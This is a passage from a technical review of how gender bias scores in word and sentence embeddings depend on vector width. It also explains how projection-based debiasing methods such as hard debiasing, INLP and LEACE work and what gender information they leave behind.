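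|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-small, query | 384 | 170 | 0.051 | 0.077 |
| E5-large, query | 1,024 | 208 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| BERT-large, averaged words | 1,024 | 101 | 0.031 | 0.100 |
| E5-mistral, similarity | 4,096 | 181 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| E5-mistral, classification | 4,096 | 24 | 0.016 | 0.203 |

From E5-small to E5-large, the width grows 2.7 times but the effective dimension grows by only 22%, so the chance baseline falls by about 10% rather than the 39% that width alone would suggest. In E5-mistral, changing the instruction in front of the text changes the effective dimension far more, even though the width stays the same. The polarity of 0.05 that was 3.2 standard deviations from the mean at 4,096 dimensions is only 0.7 standard deviations from it in E5-mistral's similarity vectors.

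These baselines describe whole texts, and the vectors of single words may be spread differently. They also assume that the gender direction is a typical difference between two vectors. If the vectors vary little along that direction, chance polarities will be smaller than these baselines. A researcher can avoid both problems by measuring the baseline directly, scoring the same occupations along the differences between random pairs of unrelated words.

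### Direct bias in wider static embeddings

Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec skip-gram vectors with different numbers of dimensions on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles. Direct bias, measured on a list of professions, fell towards zero as the number of dimensions increased. The average absolute cosine between random pairs of words also fell, so the researchers attribute the decline in bias to how cosines behave in high dimensions rather than to any loss of stereotypes.

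The order of the professions was much more stable. Rankings from narrow embeddings were unreliable, but those from embeddings with 128 or more dimensions agreed well with each other. Separately trained embeddings would not agree like this if the polarities were all chance, so the scores contain a real gender association, even though their size depends heavily on width. The instability at low widths also fits the chance baseline, since random differences between professions are larger there and can more easily hide real ones.

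In these experiments, width changed direct bias more than the choice of training text did. Mirzaev and colleagues also compared public GloVe vectors trained on different corpora and found that whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored as more biased could depend on the width. A direct bias score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the width, and corpora should be compared using vectors of the same width. Varying the lists of gendered and neutral words mattered less than varying the width, but it still mattered enough that some differences between corpora were not statistically significant, such as the difference in average scores between vectors from Reddit forums about politics and about pictures.

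### WEAT at different widths

The WEAT effect size should respond differently, because it can reach its maximum however small the individual similarities are, as *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows. The range of effect sizes expected by chance also doesn't narrow as dimensions are added. The three gender tests have eight target words in each set. If the words' vectors are random, the difference between the two sets' average associations has a standard deviation about half that of the individual words' associations. The effect size is this difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual associations, so its own standard deviation is about 0.5 for any number of dimensions.

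Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, ran the broadest test of whether WEAT scores change with the number of dimensions. They trained separate Word2Vec and fastText (a related method that also uses fragments of each word's spelling) models on English Wikipedia from November 2022, at 20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 dimensions. They also tested existing contextual models, placing the test words in short template sentences. These were five sizes of BERT, from BERT-tiny (128 dimensions) to BERT-large (1,024), and three sizes of ELMo, an earlier model, with 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions.

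They ran eight of the original WEATs and report the mean score across widths, the standard deviation (spread) and the correlation between score and width. These are the gender results:

| Method | Test | Mean | Spread | Correlation with width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (7 widths) | Career and family | 1.85 | 0.04 | −0.84 |
| Word2Vec | Mathematics and arts | 1.40 | 0.49 | −0.62 |
| Word2Vec | Science and arts | 1.26 | 0.36 | −0.56 |
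| fastText (7 widths) | Career and family | −0.49 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| fastText | Mathematics and arts | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.40 |
| fastText | Science and arts | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| BERT (5 widths) | Career and family | 0.22 | 1.25 | −0.33 |
| BERT | Mathematics and arts | 0.53 | 0.44 | −0.80 |
| BERT | Science and arts | 0.60 | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| ELMo (3 widths) | Career and family | 0.58 | 0.39 | −0.38 |
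| ELMo | Mathematics and arts | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| ELMo | Science and arts | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Rai and Awekar conclude that bias varies considerably with width but not in a uniform direction. No method's correlations have the same sign across all eight tests. The gender tests look more consistent, with ten of twelve correlations negative, which might suggest that wider vectors are less stereotyped.

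That reading doesn't apply to fastText, whose mean scores are negative. Its reversed association tends to get stronger with width on the career and mathematics tests, where the correlations are negative, and weaker on the science test, where the correlation is positive.

The correlations also rest on very few points. To pass the usual 5% threshold, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in absolute value with seven points, 0.88 with five and 0.997 with three. Only Word2Vec's −0.84 on the career test passes. ELMo's 0.93 is larger, but it is based on three points and falls well short of 0.997. If the twelve correlations were independent and there were no real relationship, at least one would still pass 46% of the time. They are not independent, because the three tests use the same models and the mathematics and science tests share some words.

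The only statistically significant change, in Word2Vec's scores on the career test, is also the smallest. Between 20 and 1,000 dimensions, a straight line fitted to the scores falls by about 0.1 on the career test, 0.9 on the mathematics test and 0.6 on the science test. The drops on the mathematics and science tests would be substantial if real, but the scores are too scattered around the lines to tell, and the model was trained only once at each number of dimensions.

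Rai and Awekar give WEAT's range as −1 to 1 and say that the spread cannot exceed 1, yet they report a mean of 1.85 and a spread of 1.25. They were almost certainly using the usual scale of −2 to 2. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) trained 300-dimensional Word2Vec vectors on Wikipedia and found effect sizes of 1.88, 1.64 and 1.51 on the same three tests, close to the Word2Vec means above. On Gigaword, a collection of newswire text, they got 1.74, 1.32 and 1.50. Changing the corpus at a fixed width therefore moved the mathematics score by 0.32, less than the spread of 0.49 across widths.

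The training method affected bias scores more than the number of dimensions did. With the same text and the same seven embedding sizes, Word2Vec averages 1.85 on the career test and fastText averages −0.49. This gap of 2.34 is many times the spread within either method. It is also odd, because Word2Vec and GloVe regularly give large positive scores on this test, so there may be a problem with the fastText vectors.

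BERT's career scores are even harder to interpret. With a mean of 0.22 and a spread of 1.25, at least one of the five sizes must have scored about −0.5 or lower, a clear reversal of the stereotype. But these scores don't isolate the effect of width, because parameter count rises with it across the five sizes. The compressed versions of ELMo also differ from the original in more than vector length.

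### Models with the same width

Models with equally long vectors can get very different bias scores, which suggests that width is not the main influence. *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, 2025) tested five commercial and open embedding models on the 100,000 most frequent words in a large vocabulary. It calculated whether each word's vector was more similar to female words, such as "she" and "daughter", or to male ones. Of the three models with 1,024 dimensions, BGE-M3 associated 54% of the words with men, Cohere's model 67% and Microsoft's E5 86%.

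The models with other widths don't suggest a trend. Google's model, which the paper lists as having 300 dimensions, associated 71% of words with men, while OpenAI's, with 1,536, associated only 37%. These percentages count only whether each word is closer to men or women, so they are unaffected by cosines shrinking in wider spaces. The models differ in nearly everything, so comparing them can't rule out a modest effect of width, but other differences clearly matter a lot.

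The same objection applies to a suggestion in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026). After explicit gender cues were removed from the text, classifiers still predicted gender most accurately from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and the paper suggests that the model's rich, high-dimensional embeddings may be the reason. The paper did not test this by varying the number of dimensions. More dimensions give a classifier more features for predicting gender, but that is different from a stronger association between an occupation and a gender.

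### Shortening the vectors of one model

A cleaner experiment would shorten one trained model's vectors and calculate the gender scores at each length, so the training text, depth and parameter count would stay the same. Matryoshka training makes this easy because it teaches a model to produce vectors whose first few hundred numbers also work on their own. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) notes that recent models such as Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding use it. With other models, a researcher can keep only the leading principal components or discard coordinates.

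Studies of reducing embedding dimensions have mostly measured how well the shortened vectors perform. In *Evaluating Unsupervised Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Pretrained Sentence Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2024) found that principal component analysis could roughly halve the number of dimensions in sentence embeddings with less than a 1% loss in performance. They knew of no work on how this affects social bias, and urged researchers to study it before people adopt the methods widely. Tsukagoshi and Sasano's later study covers classification, clustering, retrieval and sentence similarity, but not gender bias.

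Their results still suggest how gender scores might respond to shorter vectors. Keeping only the first quarter of the coordinates hardly reduced performance on any of the tasks, and choosing coordinates at random worked about as well. In classification, one 3,584-dimensional model did better with its first two coordinates than E5-large did with all 1,024. Performance on sentence similarity, however, declined steadily as the vectors got shorter. Gender scores also depend on cosines, so they will probably behave more like sentence similarity than like classification, where a trained classifier can select the most useful coordinates.

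The toy space from the first section shows how shortening could change a score. Dropping the third coordinate, which has nothing to do with gender, has these effects:

| Score | Three dimensions | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of "engineer" | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Polarity of "nurse" | −0.286 | −0.555 |
| Direct bias | 0.294 | 0.488 |
| WEAT effect size | 1.94 | 1.92 |

Dropping the third coordinate raises direct bias by two thirds, although every word's gender coordinate stays the same. The word vectors become shorter, so gender makes up a larger share of what remains. If we dropped the first coordinate instead, the gender direction would disappear.

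Randomly projecting embeddings into fewer dimensions also adds noise. Mirzaev and colleagues asked whether wide embeddings that appear to have little bias would regain it when projected this way. Direct bias would probably rise, but the rise wouldn't be evidence of hidden bias. Suppose an occupation has a polarity of 0.05 in an evenly spread space with 4,096 dimensions. In a random projection to 64 dimensions, its polarity would vary around 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.125. Its average absolute value would be 0.11, so direct bias would roughly double even though the associations hadn't changed.

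Principal component analysis complicates the comparison in a different way, because the standard method first subtracts the average vector. That subtraction removes any component the vectors share, which alone can change polarities a great deal. A fair comparison therefore sets the shortened vectors against full-length vectors that have also had the average subtracted.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test of gender scores. It audits six sentence-embedding models on 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. The score is the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within a profession, and Yadav takes a lower value to mean more bias. A base-sized E5 model scored 0.776, and a version of the same width scored 0.599 after further training through knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another's outputs. The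 difference was unstable and sometimes reversed after Yadav centred the vectors or removed their top principal components.

The way the score is calculated partly explains this, because it doesn't compare biographies of the same gender with each other. A model that spreads all biographies further apart will get a lower score even if it treats men and women alike. Still, the result suggests that a few dominant directions can matter more than hundreds of ordinary dimensions. Moving from the base to the large version of E5, which has 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, lowered the score by only 0.015 among the distilled models and 0.045 among those trained as classifiers.

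*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) removed directions chosen for their connection with gender. In GloVe, fastText and Word2Vec, removing just the first component of the gender differences brought direct bias close to zero, while WEAT changed more slowly and sometimes rose as more components were removed. One direction out of hundreds can therefore account for nearly all of the direct bias score but much less of the WEAT score.

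## How projection-based debiasing works and what it leaves behind

Removing a direction is the usual way to debias vectors as well as a way to study them. The operation is a projection, which deletes each vector's component along the direction and leaves the rest alone. For a word vector $v$ and a gender direction $g$ scaled to length 1:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot g)\,g$$

In the toy space from the first section, $g$ is the first axis, so "engineer" goes from (1, 2, 2) to (0, 2, 2) and "nurse" from (−2, 3, 6) to (0, 3, 6). Both now have a polarity of exactly 0. That was bound to happen, because $g\cdot g=1$:

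$$v'\cdot g=v\cdot g-(v\cdot g)(g\cdot g)=0$$

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so the result is the same for vectors of 3 numbers or 4,096. Direct bias along $g$ also falls to 0 by construction, so measuring that fall checks the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the stereotypes are gone.

If a researcher removes one gender direction and measures polarity along a slightly different one, a little polarity can remain. It can't exceed the sine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0.34 for an angle of 20 degrees. If the vectors were spread evenly across all directions, the typical remainder would be that sine divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For the same angle, this is about 0.02 in 300 dimensions and 0.005 in 4,096. Debiasing can therefore look more thorough in vectors with more dimensions purely by chance.

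### Hard debiasing and SentenceDebias

Bolukbasi and colleagues built hard debiasing on this projection. The first step, neutralising, removes the gender component from every word that isn't gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and rescales the resulting vector to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother", keep their gender component.

The second step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let $\mu$ be the average of the two vectors, and let a subscript $g$ mark the part of a vector that lies along the gender direction. With $\nu=\mu-\mu_g$, each word $w$ of the pair becomes:

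$$w'=\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{\|w_g-\mu_g\|}$$

Both words share the same non-gender part, $\nu$, and have opposite gender parts of equal size. A neutralised word has no gender part, so it is equally similar to both. The formula subtracts $\mu_g$ because "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of the axis in the Google News vectors and would otherwise end up identical. Equalising also removes real differences in meaning, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb. A softer version of the method only reduces these differences.

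Sentences are harder to treat because nobody can list them all. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, took sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken opinion videos, and swapped words such as "he" and "she" to make pairs. Their method, SentenceDebias, finds the first $k$ principal components of the pairs' vectors, $b_1$ to $b_k$, and removes them all from a sentence vector $h$:

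$$h'=h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot b_j)\,b_j$$

The result depends on what the method subtracts before the principal component analysis. Hard debiasing subtracts the average of each pair, which preserves the difference between its male and female members. Liang and colleagues describe subtracting from each sentence the average of all sentences of the same gender. That would remove the average difference between the genders, and the analysis would find whatever else varies between sentences. However, the subscript in their pseudocode differs from the one in their text, so they may have used pair averages.

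SentenceDebias is meant to remove gender, but it only modestly reduced BERT-base's average absolute effect size on six sentence versions of the WEAT gender tests, from 0.354 to 0.256. On one career test, the effect size went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger association in the opposite direction. ELMo's average on the same six tests fell only from 0.345 to 0.333. SentenceDebias also skips equalising and applies the same debiasing to every sentence, including ones such as "she gave birth to me", in which gender is part of the meaning.

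### Letting a classifier choose the directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced hand-picked word pairs with a classifier. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones and removes the direction it relies on, $w_1$. It then trains a new classifier on the remaining vectors, removes $w_2$, and continues until a classifier can do no better than chance. The name comes from the nullspace of a classifier, the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds with two groups amount to:

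$$v'=v-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v\cdot w_i}{\|w_i\|^2}\,w_i$$

On 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten learned directions, accuracy fell to 54.4%, but when they removed the differences between ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", it fell only to 80.7%, so gender-related information evidently extends well beyond the directions people would think of.

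INLP needs many rounds partly because of the classifier it uses. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a support vector machine, the type of classifier used on GloVe, sets its direction mainly by the words closest to the boundary between the groups. They instead projected out the difference between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning vector. One such projection reduced classification accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds.

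### Least-squares concept erasure

A single projection can be enough because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If two groups have the same average, the classifier gives them the same average score. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are both necessary and sufficient to stop a linear classifier, trained by any of the usual convex measures of error, from improving on a constant guess. Its method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

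$$x'=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors and $W$ whitens them. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the groups, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. With two groups, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, this removes at most one direction in the whitened space. If $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to:

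$$x'=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE and the single projection by Haghighatkhah and colleagues both move a vector along $\delta$, but by different amounts. The projection sets the component along $\delta$ to zero, while LEACE replaces it with the value predicted from the rest of the vector.

As a result, polarity may not fall to zero after LEACE. Suppose vectors have two coordinates that average zero, the averages for male and female words differ only in the first, and the best linear prediction of the first coordinate from the second is half the second. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with this prediction, so "nurse" moves from (−2, 3) to (1.5, 3) and its polarity changes from −0.555 to 0.447. Direct bias can therefore stay well above zero even though the usual linear classifiers can no longer detect gender in the words used to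 fit LEACE.

### Share of the space and share of the information

| Removal | Directions | Share of 300 | Share of 768 | Share of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 1 | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| LEACE, two groups | 1 | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| SentenceDebias with $k=10$ | 10 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.24% |
| INLP, 35 rounds, two groups | 35 | 11.7% | 4.6% | 0.85% |
| INLP, 300 rounds, two groups | 300 | 100% | 39% | 7.3% |

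Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT and 35 rounds on GloVe. The GloVe experiment included a third group of neutral words, and a classifier for three groups has three weight vectors, so the 35 rounds may have removed up to 105 of GloVe's 300 dimensions. *LEACE* compared INLP with the LEACE method on parts of speech in BERT-base. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

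These percentages would measure lost information only if information were spread evenly across dimensions. Removing $g$ removes a share of a word's squared length equal to its squared polarity. For a random vector, that share averages $1/d$, which is also the share of dimensions removed. For the occupations in the Google News vectors, whose average absolute polarity is 0.08, it averages at least 0.64%, about twice the 0.33% in the table. If one of 768 directions holds half the variance, removing it eliminates that half but only 0.13% of the dimensions. Variance is also an imperfect measure of information, since the coordinates that dominate BERT's cosines have little to do with what words mean.

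An experiment in *LEACE* shows the difference in models of several sizes. It removed the about 17 directions that encode parts of speech from the input to every layer. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. The last three columns give prediction error in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Model | Width | Share removed | Nothing removed | Random directions | Part-of-speech directions |
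|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 2.2% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.42% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |
| Pythia 12B | 5,120 | 0.33% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 0.42% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5,120 | 0.33% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| LLaMA 30B | 6,656 | 0.26% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |

Random removal hurt the narrowest model most and had almost no effect on the wide ones, as expected from the share of the space removed. Targeted removal, however, added 1.04 bits of error to the smallest LLaMA model and 1.34 to the largest, even though the share removed was more than a third smaller in the largest. It left the two largest Pythia models worse than a model that predicts words only from how common they are. Erasing gender should do far less damage, because gender matters much less than grammar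 for predicting most words. But the experiment shows that removing 0.3% of a space is not always harmless.

The same comparison on gender would show whether one direction is still enough in a model with thousands of dimensions. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) debiased two sizes of BERT, but they trained the models further on gender-balanced text instead of erasing a direction, so their results don't answer this question. Their prediction-based bias score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she" in BERT-base, and from 1.82 to 0.10 for "male" and "female" in BERT-large. These figures can't be used to compare the two sizes either, because the word pairs differ.

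### What happens to the scores as more directions go

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi ran a principal component analysis on the differences between gendered word pairs to identify which components to remove from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%.

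The last figure is weak evidence of a common gender direction. The differences between ten word pairs span at most ten directions, so ten components would explain all their variance even if the pairs had nothing in common. Here ten components left some variance unexplained, so there must have been more than ten pairs, but with only a few more, the total would still have to be high. The 48% is better evidence, because when Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the analysis on ten random vectors, the variance explained declined much more gradually from one component to the next.

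Direct bias collapsed after the first removal, as mentioned in the previous section. The algebra at the start of this section explains why, provided that the first component lies close to the direction used for scoring. WEAT scores changed less regularly, perhaps because removing a component unrelated to gender can strengthen the remaining leans, as it did when the toy space lost its third coordinate. The vectors moved steadily further from their original positions, and words kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours.

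Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested hard debiasing on the 300-dimensional Word2Vec vectors that they had trained on two corpora. They extended the method to remove two components, which together held more than 70% of the variance in their word pairs. These are the WEAT effect sizes before and after:

| Test | Gigaword | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.74 → 1.15 | 1.88 → 1.67 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.32 → −0.73 | 1.64 → 1.05 |
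| Science and arts | 1.50 → 0.30 | 1.51 → 1.24 |

Two of the three associations lost significance on Gigaword and none did on Wikipedia, although the width and method were the same in both columns. The large values that remain don't show that the associations are still strong, as the worked example in the first section illustrated. On the career test, which represents gender by first names, also equalising thousands of names lowered the Wikipedia score to 0.85.

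Hard debiasing also removed legitimate gender information. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". After the best version of hard debiasing, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 27.1% on Gigaword and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia.

With INLP, some of the apparent debiasing comes from having fewer dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied their single projection to GloVe and then removed 34 random directions, favouring those with high variance. The resulting WEAT scores were roughly the same as after 35 rounds of INLP. Random removal on its own tended to raise the scores slightly, so the first, targeted projection was necessary, but the later INLP rounds seem to have done little more than random removal would.

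The same experiment explains why INLP brought cosine similarities closer to human ratings. On SimLex-999, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 with INLP, to 0.478 with the projection followed by random removals, and to 0.447 with random removals alone. Whitening, which also reduces the weight of high-variance directions, had improved GloVe's score on this test. However, INLP replaced 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of randomly sampled words, compared with 8 for the single projection.

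van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, measured what INLP costs a working language model. They used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They applied INLP to its input embeddings and checked whether its final hidden state for a sentence about, say, a janitor was closer to the one for a man or for a woman. The average bias fell from about 0.3 to just above 0.01. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, barely changed over the first three rounds but grew worse from the fourth.

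Three rounds may have been enough because this model concentrates gender information unusually strongly. A classifier using only one coordinate of the embeddings identified the gender of words such as "son" and "daughter" with about 90% accuracy, compared with 93% for the whole vector. INLP was also less effective on a copy of the model saved after one pass through the training text, when gender information was more spread out. The number of directions to remove therefore depends on how a model stores gender, which cannot be inferred from its width.

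The dominant coordinate mainly marked female words. As a result, the first round strongly reduced the female lean of occupations such as "nurse" in the input embeddings, but the average male lean of occupations such as "engineer" increased. An average over all occupations would not show this difference.

### What remains after the direction is gone

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether words still group by gender after hard debiasing. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original Google News vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others, where it identified the original leaning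 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3% before debiasing.

Removing one direction leaves the groups intact because it hardly changes the similarity between neutral words. If two words have polarities $p$ and $q$ and a cosine of $c$, the cosine after removal is:

$$c'=\frac{c-pq}{\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}}$$

If "nurse" and "receptionist" both have a polarity of −0.2 and a cosine of 0.50, removing the gender component changes their cosine to 0.46/0.96, or 0.48. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to the same stereotypically female words. The change is larger for words with little else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender.

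How much of the remaining structure counts as gender bias is debatable. The most male-leaning words included "rookie" and "training camp", which would cluster together as sports terms even if nobody associated sport with men. Hall Maudslay and colleagues make a similar point about "engineer" and "car", which may be related for reasons unrelated to gender. But Gonen and Goldberg are concerned about practical effects. A program that ranks job applications could learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs whether or not those words still lean towards "he", and the 88.9% result shows that the vectors retain enough information for this to happen.

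INLP also leaves information that nonlinear classifiers can use. After 35 rounds on GloVe, a small neural network still recovered the words' original gender leaning with 85.0% accuracy. After the single projection by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, another neural network reached 81.6%. Giving male and female words the same average doesn't prevent this. If male words sit at −1 and 1 along some line and female words all sit at 0, the averages are equal, but distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) therefore uses a neural network's gradients to decide how to move each vector. The paper also notes that repeated projection shortens the vectors, eventually to zero.

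A linear cut-off can sometimes detect gender information that LEACE leaves behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can rank one group above the other even when their averages are equal. Suppose every male word scores 0, while three out of four female words score 1 and the fourth scores −3. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen female word outranks a male one 75% of the time. With equal numbers of each, a cut-off at 0.5 would classify seven out of eight words correctly.

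A projection can also remove gender information from the data as a whole but leave it within each occupation. If a coordinate is higher for female nurses than for male nurses but lower for female surgeons than for male surgeons, the two differences can cancel in the overall averages. Ravfogel and colleagues accounted for this by training each INLP classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

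### Testing for leftover gender in wide vectors

A classifier that recovers gender after debiasing is weaker evidence of remaining bias when the vectors have many dimensions, because it may be able to fit any labels. A linear classifier in $d$ dimensions has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, which are its $d$ weights and a constant. Choosing them to give $d+1$ words any set of scores means solving $d+1$ linear equations, and a solution always exists if the points are in general position (in two dimensions, three points that don't lie on a line). The classifier can therefore separate up to $d+1$ words perfectly, even if their labels are random.

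A linear classifier can fit any set of binary labels on up to 301 words in 300 dimensions and up to 4,097 words in 4,096 dimensions, provided the word vectors are in general position. The 327 occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues used exceed the first limit but are far below the second. If a classifier trained on all of them in 4,096 dimensions, its perfect accuracy on those same occupations would not be evidence that gender bias remained.

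Debiasing barely lowers the number of words a linear classifier can get right under any labelling. If INLP runs for ten rounds on 1,000 words in 4,096 dimensions, the words still span at least 989 dimensions, so some linear classifier can get at least 990 of them right however they are labelled. Someone who looked only at training accuracy would conclude that a lot of gender information remained and keep removing directions, whether or not any was left. Van der Wal and colleagues found their gender directions with just 18 words, so the first classifier was certain to separate them. Their better evidence is that bias fell for occupations outside that list.

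Testing on held-out words solves most of this problem, because a classifier that has only memorised its training labels will score about 50% on new words split equally between two groups. Gonen and Goldberg's 88.9% accuracy was measured on 4,000 such words, where chance alone would rarely move the score more than two points from 50%. Their clustering result avoids the problem because the algorithm never saw the labels.

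A second check is to assign "male" and "female" to the training words at random, repeat the whole procedure, including the debiasing, and compare the results with those for the real labels. High training accuracy with both sets of labels reflects the width of the vectors, while higher accuracy on held-out words with the real labels is evidence that the vectors still contain gender information. Related forms such as "teammate" and "teammates" need to stay on the same side of the split and share a label when the labels are shuffled. Otherwise, a classifier can do better with the real labels by matching near-duplicates, without learning anything general about gender.

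## Whether debiasing depends on vector width or model size

A projection removes a gender direction as completely from wide vectors as from narrow ones. *From Prejudice to Parity* (Rakshit et al., 2025) argues that width does matter for soft debiasing, which reduces the gender component of each word while trying to preserve its other relationships. Its method, DeepSoftDebias, replaces the matrix used in earlier versions with a neural network, and the paper concludes that wider vectors need a deeper network. One block of layers is enough for vectors of fewer than 1,024 numbers, two blocks for up to 2,048 and three for up to 4,450. The number of blocks depends on the width of the vectors, not on the parameter count of the model that produced them.

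When a debiasing method operates only on a table of vectors, the model's parameter count can affect the result only by changing what is in the table. Whether vector width determines how hard debiasing is remains an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one measures success.

### The two goals of soft debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed soft debiasing alongside their hard version. It looks for a matrix $T$ that transforms every word vector and minimises the sum of two terms:

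$$\|(TW)^\top(TW)-W^\top W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^\top(TB)\|_F^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the vectors of all words, those of $N$ are the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral, and $B$ is the gender direction. The notation $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of the squared entries. The first term grows if the transformation changes the inner products between pairs of word vectors. The second grows if neutral words keep a component along the gender direction. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. With a very large $\lambda$, the method removes the gender component of neutral words entirely, as hard debiasing does.

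$T$ has $d^2$ entries, so it grows from 90,000 entries at 300 dimensions to 16.8 million at 4,096. The number of words is less of a problem. For 400,000 words, the first term compares two tables with 400,000 rows and columns, but Bolukbasi and colleagues rewrite it to use tables with only 300 rows and columns. The two forms are exactly equal, so the rewriting can't be why the method might fail on wide vectors.

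There is a second, less obvious dependence on width. Suppose that $T$ does nothing except multiply every word's gender coordinate by $s$, and that nearly all words ought to be neutral. If $G$ is the sum of the squared gender coordinates of all the words, the two terms add up to:

$$(1-s^2)^2\,G^2+\lambda\,s^4\,G$$

This is smallest when $s^2=G/(G+\lambda)$. For 30,000 vectors of length 1 that spread evenly in all directions, $G$ is 30,000 divided by $d$, so it is 100 at 300 dimensions and 7.3 at 4,096. With $\lambda=0.2$, the best transformation keeps 99.9% of each word's gender coordinate at 300 dimensions and 98.7% at 4,096, so it does little debiasing at either width. The first term sums over pairs of words and the second over single words, so the first nearly always outweighs the second in a large vocabulary. The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the vocabulary, width and vector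 length.

Published results with $\lambda=0.2$ show larger changes than this. In Manzini and colleagues' Reddit vectors, soft debiasing raised the gender MAC from 0.623 to 0.747, while hard debiasing raised it only to 0.700. Perhaps their fitting stopped well short of the optimum, or they scaled the terms differently, or another step, such as equalising gendered pairs, caused much of the change. Human raters gave the opposite ranking. When Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd workers judge analogies generated from the Google News vectors, the share that most workers considered stereotypical fell from 19% to 6% after hard debiasing, and soft debiasing was less effective. The two studies used different vectors, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are an early sign that MAC may not measure what people mean by bias.

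### Replacing the matrix with a network

DeepSoftDebias keeps the two goals and replaces $T$ with a chain of residual blocks. A residual block adds a learned correction to its input:

$$y=x+F(x)$$

Here $F$ is a small neural network. Unlike a matrix, which applies the same linear rule to every word, it can move words differently depending on where they are in the space. Rakshit et al. give the gender term a default weight of 0.2 and advise raising it if the debiasing error doesn't fall enough for a particular model.

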